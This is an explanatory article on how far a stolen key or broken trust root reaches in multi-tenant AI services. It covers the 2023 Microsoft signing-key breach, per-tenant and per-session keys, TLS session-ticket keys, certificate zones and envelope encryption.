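# Blast-radius containment in AI systems: how far one stolen key or broken trust root spreads

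## What blast radius means and why a strong cipher does not limit it

In computer security, the blast radius of a compromise is everything an attacker can read, change or impersonate as a result. It depends on what was compromised, such as a copied key, a leaked password or a server under someone else's control, so one service has many blast radii. They can range from one account, if a thief has a single user's password, to every account, if the thief has the key that signs everyone's logins.

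Engineers limit the radius mainly by dividing a system into compartments, so that an attacker who compromises one gains no access to the others. Ship designers do the same with watertight bulkheads. Containment assumes that prevention, the separate work of keeping attackers out, will sometimes fail.

The graphics processors (GPUs) that run large language models are expensive, so providers run requests from many customers on the same machines. Those customers send contracts, source code and medical questions, and increasingly also passwords and access keys that let an AI assistant work in their email or databases. A few components therefore handle a great deal of customers' material, which makes a break-in more serious. How much damage it does depends on which secrets those components share.

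### The path of one request

Suppose an employee of a law firm asks an AI assistant to summarise a contract. The session is the employee's entire connection or conversation with the service. The law firm is a tenant, which means it is one of several customer organisations that share the service.

The request starts in the client, the app or browser on the employee's laptop. The client holds a credential, a secret such as an API key or access token that lets its holder act as a user or program. Most access tokens work for whoever presents them, so the service cannot distinguish the employee from a thief with a copy. The client and service also agree on a new key that encrypts only this connection.

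That encryption usually ends at a load balancer, a machine at the edge of the provider's network that decrypts incoming requests and spreads them over many servers. The load balancer holds the private key that proves the service's identity, the keys of every open connection, and often a ticket key, shared by many sessions, that lets returning clients reconnect quickly. How much old traffic a thief could read with the long-term keys depends on forward secrecy, the property that a stolen long-term key does not unlock sessions recorded before the theft.

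The gateway comes next. It is a program that passes requests from applications to AI models, often with stored credentials. It checks the employee's token, charges the law firm's account and picks a model. If another company runs that model, the gateway attaches a key for that company's service, and it may hold such keys for every tenant. The token check depends on a digital signature, which must come from the one signing key that the gateway's operators configured it to accept. That key is a trust root, meaning a key or component on which all other checks ultimately depend.

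The scheduler then assigns the request to a machine. The scheduler's main secret is the credential it uses to command the machines, but it also keeps a queue of prompts from many tenants.

A GPU worker, the server that runs the model, processes several users' requests at once. It stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. When two users' requests begin with the same words, the worker can reuse those results, so the users share some state as well as a machine. Some providers add confidential computing, hardware that encrypts a program's memory and prevents the machine's operator from reading it. Customers check such a machine by attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which machine and software are running, using a key that is another trust root.

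The answer travels back to the laptop and leaves copies behind. The provider stores the conversation so that the employee can return to it, perhaps encrypted under a master key, which can decrypt or derive many other keys. Logs record what each component did, and traces record the route of one request through the components.

Logs are easy to overlook because they exist for good reasons. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that operators must watch these applications for attacks after launch, and they would check the raw text of the prompt first for malicious instructions. The advice is sensible, but it gives the provider a second store of customers' text, with its own keys and access list. An attacker who gets into that store can read the text without compromising the GPU worker. The paper also has a category for text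 that crosses from one user's context into another's, which can happen without a stolen key, through mix-ups in cache lookups or shared pools of memory, for example.

Real applications are more complicated than this path. Zhang and colleagues divide a typical request into eight stages, in which the model may consult databases, call outside tools and loop back several times before it answers. Each tool that needs a login adds another credential.

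### Strength and reach

A cipher's strength is the amount of work it takes to break it without the key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tries 10^18 keys a second must try half of them on average, which takes 1.7 × 10^20 seconds, or about 5 trillion years.

A thief who copies the key from a server's memory doesn't have to search for it. Doubling the key from 128 to 256 bits would make the search far longer, but the thief would only have to copy 32 bytes instead of 16.

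The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the federal government, bases its advice on this difference. Its *Recommendation for Key Management* (revision 5, May 2020) states that when a system uses approved algorithms and key sizes, attackers may need less time and fewer resources to break into the system and get the keys than to mount a cryptographic attack.

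Ciphers lose strength as people study them, and people now use AI models in that study. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher (one in which both sides hold the same key). The attack covers 7 of the 10 rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and poses no threat to the full cipher, according to the cryptographer Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026). Meta got a similar result for another cipher, AEGIS-128L, in December. Its AI-assisted test reached four rounds of a weakened version and found no weakness in the full one, according to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026).

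HAWK, a candidate scheme for signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, fared worse. Aumasson estimates that one version has at most 108 bits of security, against a target of 128. Losing 20 bits makes an attack about a million times faster, so at the rate in the example above, it would take about 5 million years instead of 5 trillion. At Aumasson's more speculative figure of 81 bits, it would take about two weeks.

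If a cipher fails outright, any attacker can recover any key, and no containment scheme built on that cipher works. But full AES is still far too strong for an attacker to find a key by search, and making a cipher that strong even stronger does nothing about theft. How much an attacker can reach with a stolen key depends on how many sessions rely on it, how long their data lasts and which systems accept it. The designers of a service can decide all three without changing the cipher.

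### One signing key at Microsoft

The 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, is the standard example of a breach that spread widely without anyone breaking a cipher. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private panel that investigated major cyber incidents. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that the Board ties to the Chinese government, got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and R. Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

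Storm-0558 logged in with tokens it had made itself, using a copy of a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. When a user signs in, Microsoft's identity system normally issues a token, a short digital statement of who the user is, and signs it with a private key. The mail service checked the signature before opening the mailbox, but it did not compare the token with any record of tokens issued, so anyone with the signing key could make a valid token for any user the key covered.

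That key should have opened only consumer accounts, because Microsoft ran separate identity systems for consumers and organisations, each with its own keys. Customers then asked for a single address where software could look up the valid keys for both systems. Microsoft provided one but did not adequately update the software libraries that had to tell the two kinds of key apart, so organisations' mail systems began to accept the consumer key.

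The key was also long overdue for retirement, which Microsoft had planned for March 2021. Staff rotated keys in the consumer system by hand (rotation means replacing a key or credential with a new one and making the old one useless). After a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating those keys altogether. It had no automatic alert for the age of active keys.

The old key and the faulty check together gave the attackers full access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world", according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. They could have entered other Microsoft applications too. They used only a small part of this access, and Microsoft believes they held back to avoid detection. The blast radius included practically every customer, although the attackers chose only 22 organisations.

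No compartment inside Microsoft stopped the attackers. State Department analysts detected them with an alert they had written for a mailbox-access log, which was available only with a premium licence, and called Microsoft on June 16. Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24. The Board found that the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating its keys, and that without the faulty check, no organisation's mail would have been exposed.

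The Board treats the key as stolen, although one of Microsoft's 46 hypotheses about how the group got it involved a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. As of the Board's report in March 2024, Microsoft did not know how or when the theft took place. The company had written in September 2023 that the key most probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory, but six months later it publicly acknowledged that it had found no crash dump containing the key. The forged tokens carried genuine signatures, and a longer key, if stolen, would also have produced valid ones.

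The Board's main technical recommendations therefore aim to limit what a stolen key or token can reach. It recommends that providers tie keys to individual customers where they can, record every token they issue and reject any that is missing from the record, and bind each token to one session or request so that a copy is useless elsewhere. Each of these practices was already in use by at least one large cloud company. Oracle, for instance, requires every customer tenancy to have its own key pair. The record of issued tokens cannot cover outside services that merely rely on the provider's logins. At the end of 2025, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) gave government agencies and cloud providers draft federal guidance on the problem.

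### Counting what a secret opens

The reach of a secret can be given as a number. It is the count of all sessions that the secret decrypts, unwraps or authorises, over the time in which an attacker can still obtain their data. "Unwraps" covers keys that encrypt only other keys: whoever has the outer key can get the inner ones, and through them the sessions. "Authorises" covers secrets like Microsoft's signing key, which decrypt nothing and still make the service hand over the data. For a service with steady traffic,

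reach = sessions per day × share of sessions that rely on the secret × days of data within the attacker's grasp.

A service that handles 1,000,000 sessions a day and keeps each conversation for 30 days stores 30 million sessions at any moment. If it has 2,000 tenants of equal size, that is 15,000 sessions per tenant.

| Secret the thief copies | Stored sessions within reach |
|---|---|
| Master key for the whole service | 30,000,000 |
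| Master key that changes daily (one day's key) | 1,000,000 |
| Key for one tenant | 15,000 |
| Key for one tenant that changes daily (one day's key) | 500 |
| Key for one session | 1 |

The cipher is the same in every row. So is the length of the key. The reach varies by a factor of 30 million.

These figures describe the moment of the theft, and several things can increase them. If nobody notices the theft and the thief can keep collecting encrypted data, the master key exposes another million sessions every day, reaching 40 million after ten days. Deleting conversations after 30 days helps only against attackers who have not already copied them, and a thief who steals the key today may have copied the encrypted store last year.

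Rotation works better on some secrets than on others. Once a service stops accepting a stolen signing key or password, the thief's copy is worthless. A stolen encryption key, however, can still decrypt any data the thief has already copied that was encrypted with it. The provider can re-encrypt its own store under a new key, but this protects only the data the thief has not yet taken.

Equal traffic per tenant is also a simplification. If one customer accounts for a fifth of the traffic, that customer's key opens 6 million sessions, and an attacker who can choose will target that key.

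### What splitting buys

Splitting data into smaller compartments leaves the average loss unchanged. Suppose a service encrypts everything under one key, and an attacker has a 1% chance of getting that key in a given year. The expected loss is 1% of the data. If the data is instead split into ten equal compartments, each with its own key, and an attacker has the same 1% chance of getting each key, independently of the others, the expected loss is ten compartments times 1% times a tenth of the data, which is still 1%.

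The chance of losing at least one compartment in a given year rises to about 9.6%, because all ten keys stay safe with probability 0.99^10, or about 90.4%. The chance of losing everything falls from 1 in 100 to 0.01^10, which is 1 in 10^20. In nearly all the years with a loss, only one compartment falls. This happens in 9.1% of years, while two fall in 0.4% and three or more fall about once in 9,000 years.

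These numbers assume that the keys leak independently. If all ten keys are kept in one vault, a central service that stores keys and hands them out, and an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into it, the attacker gets either all ten keys or none, and the numbers are the same as for a single key. If each key can also leak on its own, the split design is worse than the single-key design it replaced.

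| Design | Expected share lost | Chance of some loss | Chance of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Ten independent keys | 1% | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| Ten keys, lost only through one vault | 1% | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Ten keys, lost through the vault or singly | 2% | 10.5% | 1 in 100 |

A better vault reduces the chance of total loss in proportion. If attackers get into it with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the probability of total loss is about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times lower than with the single key but still far higher than 1 in 10^20. No real service should rely on the second row of the table, because ten keys usually have something in common, even if it is only an administrator, a backup or a version of the same software. The chance of total loss is at least the chance of the most likely shared failure. At Microsoft, a software library was enough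 to join two sets of keys that engineers had kept apart.

In the post *Cryptographic key isolation in multi-tenant SaaS* (2026), WorkOS, which sells key storage, argues for giving each tenant its own key, because with one key for the whole application, the blast radius is the entire customer base. The company also concedes that separate keys do not stop two kinds of attack. One is a break-in at the key service itself, though special hardware that never releases the keys makes this harder. The other is the use of a valid stolen credential, because the application will decrypt the data for whoever presents it. This second attack matters a good deal for AI services, because their gateways and assistants hold many credentials.

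Separate keys can also end up together in a server's memory after they leave the vault. AWS's *Caching KMS data keys in multi-thread environments* describes how NICE Actimize, a company that detects financial crime, encrypts millions of messages a day with separate keys for hundreds of tenants. Requesting a key from Amazon's key service each time was slow and costly, so the company's servers now keep recently used keys in memory, for an hour by default. Its bill for the key service fell by 77%. The cache looks up keys by tenant, which guards against handing one tenant's key to another. But all tenants on a server share that cache, and AWS warns that the keys sit unencrypted in the program's memory. An attacker who copies that memory gets the cached keys of every tenant the server has recently handled. AWS suggests a shorter storage time where that risk matters more than the cost.

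### When smaller, more frequent losses are the better bargain

If the average loss stays at 1%, a provider needs a reason to accept nearly ten times as many incidents. The usual reason is that harm grows faster than the share of data lost. A provider that loses a tenth of its customers' conversations can replace those customers' credentials, compensate them and keep serving the rest. If it loses everything, it has to do this for all its customers at once, while customers leave and the attacker may control its recovery systems. WorkOS adds a smaller benefit, which is that when one tenant's key leaks, the provider does not need to send an emergency message to all the others.

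Splitting data into independent compartments can reduce expected harm even when the average amount of data lost stays the same. If harm grows with the square of the share lost, losing everything is a hundred times as bad as losing a tenth. With the harm of a total loss set at 100, a single key with a 1% chance of being stolen gives an expected harm of 1. Ten independent compartments, each with the same 1% chance, give about 0.11, roughly a ninth as much.

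Every breach, however small, also has a fixed cost for investigators, lawyers and notices to regulators. Splitting makes providers pay this cost more often. In the example, ten compartments are better than one key only if the fixed cost is below about 10, a tenth of the harm of a total loss. Above that, one key is better. If harm is proportional to the amount of data, splitting has no benefit, and the fixed costs make it a net loss.

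Dividing keys among compartments helps an individual tenant less than it helps the provider. A law firm's own chance of exposure is 1% a year under either design. The design only changes whether all the other tenants are exposed at the same time. For some data, a single leaked conversation is already a catastrophe. Customers with such data need better protection of each key, because compartments don't lower their chance of a loss.

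### How long one key should serve

Compartments can separate data by time period as well as by customer. NIST calls the time span in which legitimate users may use a key its cryptoperiod, and gives six reasons to limit it. Three concern code-breaking. A short cryptoperiod gives analysts less encrypted material to work on and less time for heavy computation, and it keeps an algorithm from being used past its estimated useful life. The other three concern theft and accident. A thief has less time to get past the locks and procedures around the key, a stolen key exposes less information, and an accidental leak of the key puts information from a shorter period at risk.

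The draft sixth revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) keeps all six reasons, but its suggested key lifetimes are based more on how well organisations guard their keys than on how strong the algorithms are. Barker and Barker write that the choice between one year and two depends mainly on the concern that someone is more likely to get at a key within two years than within one. They suggest a maximum of about one to three years for a private signing key, while Microsoft's was still working after about seven. The shortest-lived keys serve for a single exchange between two parties and leave nothing for a later thief to use. The publication list on NIST's *Key Management* page still showed the revision as a draft in 2026.

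A key also needs limits on how much it protects and what it is used for. NIST generally requires that each key serve only one purpose, partly because this limits the damage if the key leaks. These limits should also take into account how many machines share a key and how many copies of it exist, which is awkward for a service that runs hundreds of identical servers. Barker and Barker want systems in which "the compromise of a single key compromises as little data as possible", and give the example of a key that protects the data of one person or a few. They call an undetected compromise the worst kind. Limiting what each key covers is one of the few protections that work even then, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft.

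Shorter key lifetimes are not always safer, however. Keys for stored data tend to live longer than keys for connections because changing them means re-encrypting everything they protect, and for very large databases NIST calls the cost of a change "painfully high". Where people distribute keys by hand, frequent changes create more chances for mistakes, so a few careful changes may be safer than many careless ones. A botched change can also take a service offline. After this happened to Microsoft in 2021, the company stopped changing the keys, which removed the risk of another such outage but left a key that never expired. The Cyber Safety Review Board instead recommends frequent automated rotation, for example monthly, with monitoring of the rotation system itself.

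## Encrypted connections: one ticket key shared by many sessions

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts traffic to websites and AI services, gives each session its own key, which both sides should erase afterwards. But many servers also hold a ticket key for quick reconnection, and that one key can decrypt many sessions that otherwise share no secret.

### A fresh key for each session

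Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out the current standard. When the law firm's employee opens the AI assistant, the laptop and the provider's load balancer go through a handshake:

1. The laptop picks a random secret number, computes a public value from it and sends that value with a list of the ciphers it supports.
2. The server picks its own secret number and replies with its own public value.
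3. Each side combines its secret number with the other's public value. Both get the same shared secret, which an eavesdropper can't feasibly compute from the public values.
4. Both derive the session's keys from the shared secret and a digest of the messages so far, and encrypt everything that follows.
5. The server sends its certificate, which ties a public key to the service's name, and signs the exchange with the matching private key. Each side then sends a check value to confirm that nobody altered the messages.

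Steps 1 to 3 are usually a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. The laptop's secret is 6, so it divides 5^6 by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The server's secret is 15, so it divides 5^15 by 23 and sends the remainder, 19. The laptop then computes 19^6, the server computes 8^15, and both get a remainder of 2 after dividing by 23. Real exchanges use far larger numbers or points on an elliptic curve.

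The server uses its long-term private key only in step 5, to sign. Someone who steals the key can impersonate the service from then on but can't decrypt sessions recorded earlier, so those sessions have forward secrecy. Earlier versions of TLS also allowed the client to encrypt the secret with the server's long-term public key, so anyone who stole the matching private key could decrypt every recorded session that used this method. TLS 1.3 removed that option.

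Forward secrecy also requires both sides to erase their secret numbers and session keys. Some servers reused their secret number to save computation. For *Measuring the Security Harm of TLS Crypto Shortcuts* (2016), Springall, Durumeric and Halderman connected ten times in quick succession to each of a large set of popular websites. Of the sites that supported elliptic-curve exchanges, 15.5% used the same value at least twice. The 2026 standard forbids this reuse.

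### What a stolen ticket key opens

Resuming an earlier session takes about half the time and 4% of the processor load of a full handshake, according to a Cloudflare figure cited in *We Really Need to Talk About Session Tickets* (Hebrok, Nachtigall and colleagues, 2023). But a large service has many servers, and a returning client may reach one that has no record of the earlier session.

Tickets solve this problem. The server encrypts the session's secret under its ticket key and sends the result to the client as a ticket. When the client reconnects, it sends the ticket back, and any server with the ticket key can decrypt it and resume the session. Operators therefore often copy one key to the whole fleet. Twitter, for example, had special machines that put a new ticket key on all its web servers every 12 hours, according to *Securing Information-Centric Networking without negating Middleboxes*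 (2017). A thief with one of those keys could decrypt every session that had used tickets during its 12 hours.

To read past sessions, the thief also needs a recording of the encrypted traffic. What the recording reveals depends on the version of TLS.

In TLS 1.2, the ticket contains the session's main secret, and the server sends the ticket before encryption starts. Anyone who records the session therefore also records the ticket, and with the ticket key they can decrypt that session even if the client never returns. They can also read resumed sessions, which rely on the same main secret.

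TLS 1.3 puts a different secret in the ticket, which both sides derive from the main secret with a one-way function, so opening the ticket doesn't expose the original session. The server sends the ticket encrypted, and an eavesdropper sees it only when the client sends it back. For the resumed session, the two sides can rely on the ticket's secret alone or combine it with a new Diffie–Hellman exchange. Only the new exchange prevents someone who has stolen the ticket key from reading the rest of that session.

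| Type of resumption | Original session | Data in the first message | Rest of the resumed session |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.2 | Readable | No such data | Readable |
| TLS 1.3, old secret alone | Protected | Readable | Readable |
| TLS 1.3, with a fresh exchange | Protected | Readable | Protected |

The third column covers a TLS 1.3 feature that lets a returning client send a request with its opening message. The server hasn't replied yet, so the client can encrypt the request only with the old secret. If an AI service accepts such requests, a stolen ticket key can expose a prompt even when a fresh key exchange protects the answer. If the application resends the whole conversation with each prompt, the stolen key can expose earlier answers too. Rescorla also warns that attackers may be able to record these requests and send them again, which could matter if a prompt tells an assistant to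 do something.

An attacker who can intercept traffic can also use the stolen key to pose as the server to returning clients. In every version of TLS, only a full handshake prevents this. A fresh key exchange isn't enough, because the server doesn't present a certificate when it resumes a session.

The service from the previous section has 1,000,000 sessions a day, and we can suppose that half are resumptions, the share that Firefox reported in March 2016. If the service issues a ticket in every session and keeps one ticket key for 30 days, a thief who has recorded all the traffic can read 30 million sessions under TLS 1.2. Under TLS 1.3 without fresh key exchanges, the thief can read 15 million. With fresh exchanges, the thief can read only the data in the first messages of those 15 million. Changing the key every 12 hours would divide each figure by 60.

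Tickets expire, after at most seven days in TLS 1.3, but a thief who has the ticket key can still decrypt an expired ticket and read the secret inside. The exposure ends only when the operator has erased the key from every server.

### How long websites keep their ticket keys

Springall and colleagues connected to the million most popular websites in the Alexa ranking every day for nine weeks, from March to May 2016. Most tickets carry an identifier for the ticket key, so the team could detect key changes without decrypting any tickets. The long-term results cover 291,643 sites that stayed in the ranking throughout and had browser-trusted certificates. Of these, 41% used a different ticket key each day, but 22% used the same key for at least 7 days and 10% for at least 30.

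The team also measured how long servers kept session records and reused Diffie–Hellman values, then took the longest-lived secret at each site. At 38% of the sites, someone who broke into the server more than 24 hours after a connection could still decrypt it. At 22%, this was possible after more than 7 days, and at 10%, after more than 30 days. About 90% of sites with trusted certificates supported forward-secret key exchange, so a survey that checked only for that support would have missed the problem. The true periods may be longer, because outsiders can't see whether a server erases its old keys.

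Many sites also shared their keys. The largest group had 62,176 domains, all at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites. Cloudflare changed its key within a day. The company Jack Henry & Associates ran 79 bank and credit union sites that used one key for 59 days, then all switched to another shared key. Multiplying sites by days gives 4,661 for the banks' key and up to 62,176 for a single Cloudflare key, about 13 times as much. This comparison ignores differences in traffic, but it shows that a widely shared key can expose many sites even if it is changed daily.

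A later survey, *Tracking Users across the Web via TLS Session Resumption* (2018), collected over 16 million tickets in 31 days. It found that 73% of the sites using tickets changed their key within three days, while 10% kept the same key for more than two weeks.

Hebrok and colleagues looked for ticket keys that an attacker could guess. They read the code of 12 open-source programs and found their ticket handling generally secure, then tested tickets from real servers against predictable keys. In a trial scan in April 2021, 1,923 of the 53,059 servers that issued tickets sometimes used an all-zero key. Of these, 1,903 were Amazon load balancers serving about 1.9% of the 100,000 most popular sites. The load balancers used AES-256, the version of AES with the longest key, but anyone who guessed the all-zero key could decrypt the tickets encrypted with it.

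The cause was a fault in Amazon's key rotation, which is supposed to limit the damage from a stolen key but in this case let attackers succeed without stealing one. Amazon fixed the fault promptly and said it mostly affected servers that redirect visitors to another address, though those connections can still carry login cookies. An August 2022 scan of the public internet, using a list of 144 predictable keys, found only 189 affected servers among the 29.6 million that issued tickets. The team recommends that software check each new ticket key before using it, and a test for all zeros would have caught most cases.

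The newest study, Hebrok, Storm and colleagues' *STEK Sharing is Not Caring*, measured the sharing of ticket keys, technically called session ticket encryption keys (STEKs). It found six groups of hosting providers whose servers could resume a session for one customer's site and then serve another's. One of these providers was Fastly, which had kept the same ticket key throughout the nine weeks of the 2016 study. At such a provider, a malicious customer who could reroute a victim's traffic might receive requests meant for another site without stealing any key. The victim's browser would not detect this, because it does not require a certificate when it resumes a session.

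These studies measured websites in general and give no separate figures for AI providers, so it remains unknown how long those companies keep ticket keys or how many servers share each one. Outsiders could find out part of this by connecting to an AI provider's service every day and comparing the key identifiers. If the provider uses a delivery network such as Cloudflare, its users' sessions may depend on a ticket key that the network shares among thousands of unrelated sites.

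### Limiting the ticket key

The older ticket standard recommends a new ticket key every 24 hours. This has little effect on clients, since one with an outdated ticket goes through a full handshake instead. Requiring a fresh key exchange at every resumption reduces the computation saved, although the server still skips the certificate and signature. Google's TLS library, BoringSSL, always includes a fresh key exchange when it resumes a TLS 1.3 session.

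A provider can also avoid using a ticket key by storing each session's secret in a database and giving the client only a reference number. Once the provider deletes a record, a later thief can't recover it. But every server must be able to reach the database, and a thief who copies it gets the secret of every session still in it.

*LURK-T* (2025) describes another approach, which keeps the private key and resumption secrets in a separate service so that an attacker who breaks into a web server doesn't find them there. This works for resumption secrets only if the service also generates the server's secret number for the Diffie–Hellman exchange. The service then has to take part in every full handshake.

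The delay from these measures matters less for AI services than for most websites, because a full handshake usually adds a fraction of a second, while a language model may take many seconds to finish its answer.

### Separate connections inside the cluster

If the provider sends prompts unencrypted from the load balancer across its internal network, an attacker listening there can read every tenant's traffic without a key. Encrypting the whole network with a single key would help little, because every machine would hold a copy.

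In a segmented design, each hop has its own TLS connection with its own keys. One runs from the load balancer to the gateway, another from the gateway to the scheduler, and so on to the GPU worker. Both ends of each connection present certificates. Each running program has its own certificate and private key. A certificate authority, a service whose signature the other programs accept, renews the certificate every few hours. Every program along the path can still read the prompts it handles. Apple's Private Cloud Compute avoids this by encrypting requests from the user's device to a chosen server.

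Suppose a provider has 1,000 GPU workers in ten zones of equal size, and gives each worker certificates that last 12 hours.

| Stolen private key | Workers the thief can impersonate | When the access ends |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's | 1 | Within 12 hours, when the certificate expires |
| One zone's certificate authority's | 100 | When other systems stop trusting that authority |
| A certificate authority's for all zones | 1,000 | When all systems stop trusting that authority |

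A thief with one worker's key can call any service that accepts that worker. The thief can also redirect traffic to receive prompts meant for the worker. The 12-hour limit holds only if the thief has lost access to the machine, because otherwise the thief can copy each new key when the worker renews its certificate. A stolen authority key is more dangerous because the thief can issue new certificates, including ones for the zone's gateways and schedulers. None of these keys can decrypt recorded sessions that began with a full forward-secret handshake.

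Separate authorities contain the theft only if workloads in each zone reject certificates from other zones, except at the few points where traffic has to cross. Providers often have one root authority certify all the zone authorities. If every workload accepts anything the root has approved, a thief with the root key can enter all ten zones.

Short-lived certificates also make the cluster dependent on the system that issues them. If each worker renews after six hours, the authorities issue 4,000 certificates a day, compared with about three a day if certificates lasted a year. An outage of more than six hours would start to cut workers off.

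Shared ticket keys can undo this separation too. In their study of key sharing, Hebrok and colleagues set up two sites on one server, each accepting client certificates from a different authority. They tested Apache, nginx, Caddy and LiteSpeed, and on all four a client with access to one site could get into the other. A returning client doesn't present its certificate again, and Apache, nginx and Caddy seemed to check only that it had presented a valid one before, not which one. On LiteSpeed, the client didn't need a ticket. Some of these bypasses required particular settings, and the team reported all of them to the developers. The study doesn't show the same problem between zones on separate servers. Where zones do share a server, turning off tickets for internal connections is a precaution that adds little overhead, because those connections tend to stay open for a long time.

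TLS 1.3 can change a session's keys during a long connection, but it computes each new key from the previous secret, so a thief who copies that secret once can compute all the later keys and read the rest of the connection. The IETF, the internet standards body, warns about this risk in a draft (2026). Its *Extended Key Update for TLS* (2024) quotes the French cybersecurity agency's advice for a related protocol, which is to renew keys, for example, every hour and every 100 GB of data. If each renewal includes a fresh key exchange, an eavesdropper has to steal a new secret every time.

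### The algorithm as a shared component

Sessions at different companies may share no key but still rely on the same algorithm, so a serious flaw in that algorithm puts them all at risk at once.

The attack on the signature scheme HAWK in July 2026 shows how suddenly an algorithm can weaken. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a NIST candidate. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found and checked a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack cuts the expected work of recovering a private key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Leiden University, which helped develop HAWK, also reports the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

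HAWK was not in use, and its larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the original security level, but HAWK would lose much of its appeal. Researchers completely broke SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's post-quantum programme, in an hour on a laptop.

How a broken algorithm affects TLS depends on what the algorithm does. An attacker who can forge signatures in a scheme such as HAWK can impersonate servers until operators switch to another scheme, but can't read sessions that ended before the break. Breaking a key-agreement algorithm such as SIKE also exposes recordings of old sessions, so attackers can store encrypted traffic today and wait for a quantum computer or a new mathematical attack.

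Hybrid key exchange guards against this by running two algorithms in one handshake. The client sends a public value for a conventional elliptic-curve exchange and a public key for a post-quantum algorithm such as ML-KEM, which NIST has standardised. The server replies with its own elliptic-curve value and a second secret, encrypted with the client's post-quantum key. Both sides then derive the session keys from both secrets. An attacker must break both algorithms to read the session, so neither a quantum computer that breaks the elliptic-curve exchange nor a newly found flaw in ML-KEM is enough on its own. In a common pairing, X25519 with ML-KEM-768, the post-quantum part adds about 2.3 kilobytes to the handshake.

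The IETF's *TLS 1.3 Extension for Using Certificates with an External Pre-Shared Key* describes another safeguard, which mixes in a secret that both sides received in advance. An attacker then has to learn that secret as well as break the key exchange. But if an operator gives a group of machines the same secret, a break-in at any of them exposes it, and the group's sessions lose this protection.

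A stolen ticket key exposes as much data with hybrid key exchange as with conventional exchange. The ticket contains a secret that the two sides have already agreed on, so a thief who can decrypt the ticket doesn't need to break either of the hybrid's algorithms. If a service uses hybrid exchange for new sessions but resumes them with the old secret alone, the thief can read every resumed session. If it runs a new hybrid exchange at each resumption, the thief can read only the data in the first message.

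## Encrypting stored conversations: a master key, a key per tenant or a key per session

Both sides can erase a connection's keys when it closes, because nobody needs to decrypt that traffic again. But the law firm's employee may return to a stored conversation three weeks later, so the provider must keep a key that can decrypt it. The provider can choose how much other data that key decrypts.

### Wrapped keys and derived keys

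Providers commonly use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the content and a master key encrypts the data key. Saving a conversation takes four steps:

1. The application generates a random data key.
2. It encrypts the conversation with that key.
3. It sends the data key to a key service, which encrypts ("wraps") it under a master key that never leaves the service.
4. It stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted conversation and erases the unwrapped copy.

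To read the conversation later, the application sends the wrapped key back to the key service and receives the data key. A thief who copies only the database can't read anything in it. The key service handles only a few bytes per conversation, however long the text is.

Key derivation lets a service use many keys without storing them. A one-way function computes each key from the master key and a label, such as "tenant 417", which doesn't have to be secret. The same inputs always give the same key, so the service can recompute it when needed. Someone who steals the key for tenant 417 can't use it to work out the master key or the key for tenant 418.

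Either method can produce a chain with a master key at the top, a key for each tenant below it, and a key for each session at the bottom. The table applies to a thief who also has a copy of the encrypted conversations.

| What the thief steals | If the keys are random and wrapped | If the keys are derived |
|---|---|---|
| One session's key | That conversation | That conversation |
| One tenant's key | All of that tenant's conversations | All of that tenant's conversations |
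| The master key | Everything | Everything |
| The master key, after the provider deleted one session's key | Everything except that conversation | Everything, including that conversation |

The two methods differ only in the last row. Deleting every copy of a random key, wrapped or not, destroys it. Anyone who has the master key and the label can recompute a derived key, so deleting it achieves nothing while both survive.

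### Three levels of keys at Ariso.ai

HashiCorp's *High-performance envelope encryption at Ariso.ai with Vault* describes a design that combines both methods. This is a vendor's account, since HashiCorp sells Vault, the key service the design uses. Ariso.ai makes Ari, a workplace assistant that connects to a company's calendars, documents and chat tools. Ari stores messages, meeting transcripts, personal reflections and access tokens for other services. Ariso used to manage its encryption keys by hand and keep them in environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. One stolen key would have exposed every organisation's data.

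Ariso now encrypts data in 21 database tables with random data keys. Vault encrypts each data key with another key, which it derives from a master key and a label. The label identifies an organisation for shared material such as meeting transcripts, a user for personal messages and reflections, or a session for short-lived conversations and notes.

Vault derives all three kinds of key directly from the master key, so an organisation's key does not give access to its users' keys. A thief with the data key for an organisation's shared material could read its meeting transcripts but not an employee's private messages. That theft would expose more if the keys formed a chain in which the tenant's key unlocked everything below it.

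An attacker who breaks into the application gets much further. The application keeps unwrapped data keys in memory for up to an hour, and it can have Vault unwrap others. It also writes the label into each request, so the attacker can name any organisation, user or session. The labels would stop this attacker only if Vault, or a program in front of it, independently checked whom each request was for.

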